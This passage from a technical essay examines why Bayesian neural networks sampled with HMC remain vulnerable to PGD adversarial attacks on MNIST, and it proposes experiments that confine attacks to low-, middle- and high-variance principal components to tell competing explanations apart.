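Low variation in the data doesn't guarantee vulnerability either. Bortolussi and colleagues point out that even when data lie on a low-dimensional surface, a network can be robust at many points on it.

### Attacks on what the data do determine

*On margin-based generalization prediction in deep neural networks* (2024) compared adversarial perturbations with the principal components of the training data. The components with the most variance contributed very little to the perturbations, which agrees with the idea that attacks move images away from the data. But the largest individual contributions came from components in the middle of the ranking, not those with the least variance. A large training set can determine a network's response along such middle components quite well.

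An attack can work in these directions because all the plausible networks agree. Suppose a faint feature is +0.05 in every image of one class and −0.05 in every image of the other. A network that multiplies this feature by a parameter of 60 gets log-odds of 3 for the correct class. If the training data strongly support that value, every network in the average will have a parameter near 60. Lowering the feature by 0.1 in an image of the first class then changes the log-odds from about 3 to about −3 in all of them. The averaged probability of the true class drops from about 0.953 to about 0.047, and the networks hardly disagree.

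Here the posterior has contracted as it should, and the parameters are not random. The classifier fails because the range of models, or the prior, allows it to rely heavily on a faint feature. The 2024 paper could not confirm that its perturbations used such predictive features. If they did, that would explain why single networks, dropout and HMC all fail, and why random noise does little harm. In 784 dimensions, a random change as long as the adversarial one would typically move any one such feature by only a twenty-eighth of that length.

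### Cause of the weakness or loss of protection

The evidence is against the claim that averaging causes the vulnerability. Ordinary networks also fail at the standard limits, and at smaller limits Feng and colleagues found no marked difference between ordinary and averaged networks. Where Bortolussi and colleagues found a difference, HMC was more robust than ordinary training, although their attack may have favoured HMC. Averaging could still add a weakness of its own, particularly in a fully connected network with accurately sampled parameters, but an attacker who can already reduce accuracy to nearly zero doesn't need to exploit it.

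The claim about lost protection is harder to dismiss. Supporters of averaging expected the networks to disagree on inputs far from the data, without drifting together towards a wrong answer. Parameters that the data leave undetermined do make the networks disagree, but the ReLU can turn that disagreement into a common drift. A prior that prevented the drift might preserve some protection. Ordinary networks also fail, but this doesn't count against the claim, because nobody expected them to have this protection.

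HMC's detection scores are evidence against exact inference being the only cause of the attacks' success. If accurate sampling had destroyed the protection, HMC should have done worst. Instead, its labels failed about as often as those of methods that need less computation, and on MNIST its uncertainty revealed many more of the attacked digits. The same random parameters could both lower accuracy away from the data and raise disagreement there, so the scores don't rule out the accuracy failure in HMC. They also come from the short sampling run, but they suggest that better inference adds to whatever protection the uncertainty provides.

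Agreement among all the plausible networks on faint features still explains the lost protection at least as well as the undetermined parameters do. If that agreement is the cause, changing the prior only along low-variance directions would not help much.

### Experiments that would decide

PGD confined to chosen directions could separate these explanations. Izmailov and colleagues varied the direction but used random noise, while Feng and colleagues used PGD but let it move in every direction. The combined experiment would have four steps:

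1. Train a fully connected network on MNIST in three ways: HMC with the usual Gaussian prior, MAP training with that prior, and HMC with EmpCov, the prior that is narrow along low-variance directions.
2. Compute the principal components of the training images and choose 50 with the lowest variance, 50 from the middle and 50 with the highest.
3. Run PGD on the loss of the averaged prediction, projecting every step onto one of these groups, and limit the Euclidean length so that each group gets the same allowance. Repeat with no restriction on direction.
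4. As a control, apply random changes of the same length within each group.

The table gives the results that each explanation would lead one to expect.

| Explanation | PGD in low-variance directions | Unrestricted PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Averaging causes the vulnerability | Only HMC with the usual prior fails | HMC with the usual prior does clearly worse than MAP |
| Undetermined parameters cancel the protection | Only HMC with the usual prior fails | HMC with EmpCov does clearly better than MAP and than HMC with the usual prior |
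| All plausible networks rely on the same faint features | Any weakness there explains little | All three fail alike |

The control would also test the sampler. In directions that never varied in the training data, PGD should do no more damage to an exact average than a random change of the same length. If it does much more damage to the sampled average, the sampled networks are too few or too similar. The perturbation limits should start well below 0.3, so that the methods' scores can still differ. Recording the entropy would also be useful, since EmpCov could make labels more robust while reducing the disagreement that reveals an attack.

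The experiment would take a modest amount of compute. Izmailov and colleagues needed about an hour and a half on one eight-core TPU device to sample their fully connected MNIST network. No known attack on a BNN is confined to low-variance directions, though one may exist.

Attacks at several temperatures would be a useful second test. At T = 0.01, the reach through 67 black pixels falls from about 2.5 to 0.25 standard deviations of the original prior. Izmailov and colleagues tried temperatures of 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001 on corrupted images but not under attack. Feng and colleagues report no attacks at different temperatures.

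Lowering the temperature is less selective than using EmpCov, because it also shrinks disagreement that may be useful. If undetermined parameters reduce robust accuracy while the rest of the disagreement increases it, robust accuracy should peak at an intermediate temperature and be higher still with EmpCov at T = 1. If robust accuracy instead stays flat from T = 1 down to the MAP solution, neither the undetermined parameters nor the disagreement has much effect on the attack's success.
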